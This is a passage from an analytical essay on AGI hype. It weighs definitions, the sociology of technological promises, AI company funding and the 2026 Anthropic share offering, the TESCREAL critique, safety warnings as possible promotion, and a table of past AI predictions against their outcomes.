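Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cannot rule out the reply that AGI only needs a better definition, but they expect people to keep projecting hopes and fears onto the word however carefully researchers define it. Both views have since had some support. Hendrycks and colleagues have scored models against a precise definition, so at least one version of AGI is measurable. But Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman announced AGI's arrival without naming any definition.

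In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Companies apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, transcribe speech and match photographs. Bender writes that using one name for all of them suggests a single machine that can learn anything, when they are separate systems built for different purposes.

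That was a good description of AI for most of its history, and it still fits specialized systems such as those that predict protein shapes. It doesn't fit the leading language models of 2026. GPT-6 Astra, a single model, has worked on mathematical proofs, office tasks and AI research, though not equally well. Customers can use it for such work without knowing whether it has a single quantity called intelligence.

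Many claims about AGI's effects can be tested without defining AGI. In February 2025 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said that the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10 percent". That is a clear test, and AI has not brought growth close to that rate. Hassabis's claim of "ten times the Industrial Revolution" would be just as clear if it had a unit and a starting date.

### How promises attract money

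Sociologists were studying technological promises long before ChatGPT. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) propose looking "at" the future instead of "into" it. They ask what a promise does now, such as raising money, coordinating researchers or making an uncertain project seem manageable, rather than whether it will come true. Their main case is transplanting animal organs into people, where expectations changed greatly as the risks of rejection and new diseases became clearer.

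Promises matter most when a field has no product to show. A company still developing a treatment can't point to patients, as an insulin maker can, so it has to rely on its prospects. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, says that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the results. But promises can also help to bring about what they predict, because people who believe in AGI fund the chips and researchers needed to build it.

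Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies this approach to AGI. Ordinary hype surrounds a particular product and fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilization at some undefined time, so no single disappointment can end it. It works roughly like this:

1. Nobody defines AGI exactly, so investors, governments and scientists can each imagine the version they want.
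2. Its supporters say it is close enough to need money now, but far enough away that nobody can hold them to a date.
3. The money pays for data centers and new models, which make the promise look more credible.
4. AGI comes to seem inevitable, and anyone who wants to regulate it seems to be standing in the way of progress or helping China.

Belsunces Gonçalves also points out that one person can sell both the problem and the solution. Sam Altman's OpenAI is trying to build AGI, while another of his ventures, Worldcoin, offers an identity and finance system for a world with AGI.

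The theory explains well why vagueness is useful to people who are raising money. It is less good at showing that the promises are false, because overpromising is already part of the definition of deep hype. An accurate forecast of a large, distant change would also be hard to verify today and attractive to investors. Some of the forecasts are also less vague than the theory requires. Belsunces Gonçalves mentions Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Many years later, Legg still gave the same odds and date for "minimal AGI", so his date had not receded.

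The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centers by reasoning that people are not organized well enough to solve climate change, so AGI has the best chance of doing it. This form of argument can justify almost any harm, because even a small chance of a large enough benefit outweighs a harm that is certain. Nobody has to explain how AGI would persuade governments to cut emissions.

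### The sums at stake

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI laboratory to sell shares to the public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The offering raised a record $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reports that Anthropic was unprofitable under standard accounting rules and had committed to spending $900 billion on computing in the coming years. The company's share of the proceeds, about $79 billion, covers 9% of that.

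Buyers at that price were paying mainly for what they expected AI to become. At a valuation of 25 times annual profit, Anthropic would have to earn $60 billion a year to justify its offer price. Such a profit seems plausible if people widely believe that AI will do a large part of the world's work, but not if they see it as a useful kind of office software.

The seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). They would keep about $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each. The pledge reduces their personal interest in the share price but does not remove it, and it gives the charities that expect the money an interest in the share price too.

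Some of the best-known economists who study AGI now work for or advise AI laboratories. Anton Korinek joined Anthropic in March 2026, on leave from the University of Virginia, to study how transformative AI could change the economy. Alex Imas is Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, where he wrote *The Economics of Intelligence* with Koh and Legg. Pascual Restrepo is an adviser to Anthropic.

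Their published work does not read like advertising. Imas writes that the economy seems "almost remarkably unchanged" despite the progress of AI agents. Korinek told Cole that the amount being spent on server farms would be hard to justify if AI had not improved over the previous year. He began working on the economics of AI in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT and long before he took the job.

Selection bias is a subtler problem than dishonesty. An AI laboratory naturally hires economists who already think AGI is important, and it can give them data, computing power and time that other economists lack. Even if every paper were honest, the public would then see more research from people who expect AGI to have large effects. Published models offer some protection because a critic can change an assumption and see how the results change, but internal company data offer much less.

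### The criticism of ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, published the best-known version of the third criticism in 2024. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these involve improving people through technology, creating superhuman minds or giving great weight to the distant future. Rationalism and effective altruism are communities that try to reason better and to do good more effectively, respectively.

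*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, summarizes their argument that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the 20th century, and that many of that movement's prejudices survive among the people building AGI. According to the page, the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while their makers use talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid accountability.

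Replying in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the label identifies something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he thinks it could kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks any delay will cost lives. Yet both assume, among other things, that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Outsiders may not notice how unusual these assumptions are. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to settle space or live forever.

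Brennan also argues that the main disagreement is about facts, and that neither side needs an unusual theory of ethics. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, while someone who does not will worry more about climate change.

The history of an idea can explain why people took it up, but not whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were both eugenicists, but their method is still valid. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, co-written by the leading longtermist William MacAskill, exaggerates in claiming that AI's research effort is growing 500 times as fast as humanity's, but a reader can find the mistake with arithmetic, without knowing his ethics. The economic case also has supporters, such as Jones, whose models don't include space colonies or future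 generations.

The criticism is more useful as an explanation of why companies pursue AGI instead of other goals. Nothing in economics requires AI to be one machine that can replace a person at everything. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Gebru and Torres argue that such a machine is also bad engineering, because nobody can test a product under its normal operating conditions if it is meant to work in any conditions. A company that makes a tool for reading heart scans can at least specify which patients and scanners the tool is for.

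### What a motive proves

The central argument about AGI is much older than the present investment in AI, so that investment did not persuade its early proponents. I. J. Good published his version in 1965, when he had no AI company to promote, and Ray Solomonoff worked out his equations in 1985. Robin Hanson's history of growth modes appeared in 1998, twelve years before DeepMind was founded.

Bender shows, however, that people were using promises about AI to raise money before any of these works appeared. John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a grant proposal, and Bender says it was already marketing. The term grouped a varied set of problems together and distinguished the project from cybernetics, a neighbouring field led by Norbert Wiener. The US and British governments later cut their support, after reports in 1966 and 1973 found much enthusiasm and few results.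 The Reagan administration then spent a billion dollars on a military AI programme that the AI Now Institute describes as a universally acknowledged failure.

The field has always had a motive to exaggerate, which is a good reason to give little weight to a company's word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years, and a company that sells AI says it will. If the company would be certain to say this when it was true and 80% likely to say it when it was false, the reader's estimate should rise only to 24% (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8)). If an independent expert would say it 60% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, the expert's statement should raise the estimate from 20% to 60%.

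This discount applies to a company's opinions, but not to evidence that others can check. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's internal models came the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. The timing was excellent publicity, but the proof would be just as valid if the company had planned it that way. The discount partly applies to METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, because outsiders can see only some of the evidence.

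### The economists' statement

People outside the companies have also begun to make the claim. On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". According to the statement, as quoted in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could drive a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in much less time. The signatories ask leaders to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

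Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the organizers' press release, counts sixteen Nobel laureates among the signatories, while Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026) gives fifteen. One is Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 forecast that AI would have a very small effect on productivity. His signature is hard to explain as promotion. It is also weak evidence that he now expects explosive growth, because the statement describes only what "may" and "could" happen, and someone who gave such a transformation a 10% chance could honestly sign it. His own comment was about redirecting AI to reduce its risks, which is also weak evidence that he expects such growth.

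The statement also had ties to the industry. Korinek was one of its four organizers. Reuters reports that the signatories included OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and Lichtenberg (2026) also lists the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Economists disagree about what will happen. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, eight expected AI to make no net difference to the number of jobs, five expected a net loss and three a net gain, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR and another of the statement's organizers, said, "We are driving in the fog". The statement is stronger evidence that a large effect is now taken seriously than that such an effect is likely.

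### Do warnings advertise the product?

Some of the people who make the largest claims also ask for limits on their own work. In May 2023 Altman warned the US Senate about the dangers of AGI. In 2026 Hassabis proposed a US-led body to test advanced models, and Amodei called for slower progress. Companies do not normally advertise a product by saying it might be dangerous and they should develop it more slowly.

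Critics argue that warnings about AI's dangers also promote it. The AI Now Institute argues that warnings about human extinction portray flawed systems as all-powerful, which encourages people to use them and governments to race for them. It compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that warnings let company leaders present themselves as the responsible guardians of a technology that only they understand. Before ringing the opening bell on the day of Anthropic's share offering, Amodei spoke of the "gigantic difference" that an obsession with safety would make to how AI turns out. The remark was both a warning and a reason for investors to prefer Anthropic to its competitors.

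If both promises and warnings count as promotion, though, nothing a company leader could say would count against the promotion theory. Critics find the same fault in claims about AGI. A better test is how much a leader stands to lose by giving a warning. A leader loses nothing by giving a speech about extinction, but a binding limit on training would be expensive for a company that has already agreed to spend $900 billion on computing.

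Even this test is imperfect, because a rule can hurt competitors more than the company that proposes it. Mandatory safety tests, for example, would burden a start-up with ten employees more than a large laboratory that can afford a department to handle them. A cap on the largest training runs would mainly restrict the leading companies, so a leading company that asked for a cap would be more credible than one that asked for licences and paperwork. The most convincing evidence would be a company giving up revenue for safety when no law required it and no competitor did the same.

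The warnings also come from people with no product to sell. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, signed the July statement and warned against letting market forces decide the outcome. Good's original argument included a condition about keeping the machine under control, and he made it when no such machine existed to advertise.

### Past predictions

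Brown and Michael observe that people tend to rewrite their old expectations to fit what happened later. Therefore, only predictions with a date and exact wording are very useful for comparing the two sides. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the most famous such prediction in 1965. Several others come from Belsunces Gonçalves and the AI Now Institute. The two on driving come from Thais (2024), *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, and Cory Doctorow's from Kagan-Kans (2026), *The left is missing out on AI*.

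| Date | Who | Prediction or claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Herbert Simon | Machines will be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do" | Wrong |
| 2015 | Elon Musk | Self-driving is "almost…a solved problem" | Wrong by years |
| 2022 | Max Chafkin, journalist | "Self-driving cars are going nowhere" | Overtaken |
| May 2023 | Gary Marcus, psychologist | "We're not that close" to AGI | No date given |
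| April 2024 | Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human "around the end of next year" (Ars Technica's headline) | Wrong |
| September 2024 | Sam Altman | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | Open; 3,000 days end in December 2032 |
| October 2024 | Dario Amodei | Powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", or much later | Not clearly met |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman | In 2025, agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | First part true, second not yet true of most firms |
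| 2025 | AI Now Institute | AI "cannot, in fact, create" | Overtaken |
| December 2025 | Cory Doctorow, writer | "AI is just a word guessing program" | Overtaken as a guide to what AI can do |

These well-known examples are not a fair sample, so they cannot show which side is right more often. People who build AI have usually been wrong about dates, nearly always predicting advances too early. Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 is a clear case, since agents were still failing nearly all of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects that October. Sceptics have more often erred by saying that AI could not do something that it then did.

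Predicting a technology too early and wrongly calling it impossible are mistakes that do not cancel out. A missed date shows that the speaker misjudged the difficulty, but the technology may still arrive, whereas a single example refutes a claim that something is impossible. People have made both mistakes about self-driving cars. Musk was wrong to call the problem nearly solved in 2015, and Chafkin was wrong to dismiss the technology in 2022, since Kapoor and colleagues now consider self-driving cars safer than human drivers.

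In 2026 AI proved theorems that nobody had known how to prove. The AI Now Institute wrote that AI can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made, and a defender of that claim could say that the proofs recombine existing methods. But most proofs by people do too, and if remixing can settle the Riemann hypothesis, being restricted to it is not much of a limitation. Doctorow was roughly right about the mechanism, since language models do produce text one token at a time, but he was wrong to treat it as a limit on what they can achieve.

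Some sceptical claims cannot be tested. Tyler Austin Harper, a writer for The Atlantic, argued in the summer of 2025 that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything". No proof or finished project could refute this, because Harper could always say that the model had produced it without understanding. Amodei's forecast has a similar weakness, because a date that could be "as early as 2026" or much later allows for almost any outcome.

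Researchers' own doubts are harder to dismiss. In a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They could be right even if AGI arrives, because developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning, not on scaling alone.

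The sceptics' record is better on the economy than on the technology. Mathematicians who doubted AI in 2025 have had to change their minds. Altman's forecast for 2025 is one of the few in the table that mention business results. Most of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' 2026 survey had still seen no effect on productivity, and economists who doubted that AI would soon raise growth have not had to revise their view.
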